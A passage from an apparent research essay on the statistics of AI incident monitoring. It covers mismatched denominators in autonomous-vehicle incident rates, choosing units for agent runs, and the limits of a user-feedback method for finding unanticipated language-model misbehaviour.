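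An incident rate can also mislead if its denominator is poorly matched. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents involving autonomous vehicles by miles driven and gets an average of 1.67 per million miles. The incidents come from several jurisdictions, but the miles come only from California, so the rate is probably too high. For agents, the tester would also have to choose a unit for the denominator. A run that answers one question has a very different chance of catastrophe from a run that works unsupervised for a day with access to a company's servers.

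Incidents can still show what kinds of failure occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data but doesn't give crash rates. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses people's responses to a language model to find misbehaviour nobody had thought to test for. The method depends on users noticing that something went wrong. Researchers would also need to know how many conversations it had searched and what share of the failures it had caught before they could check the failure probabilities they extrapolate from samples of a model's answers.
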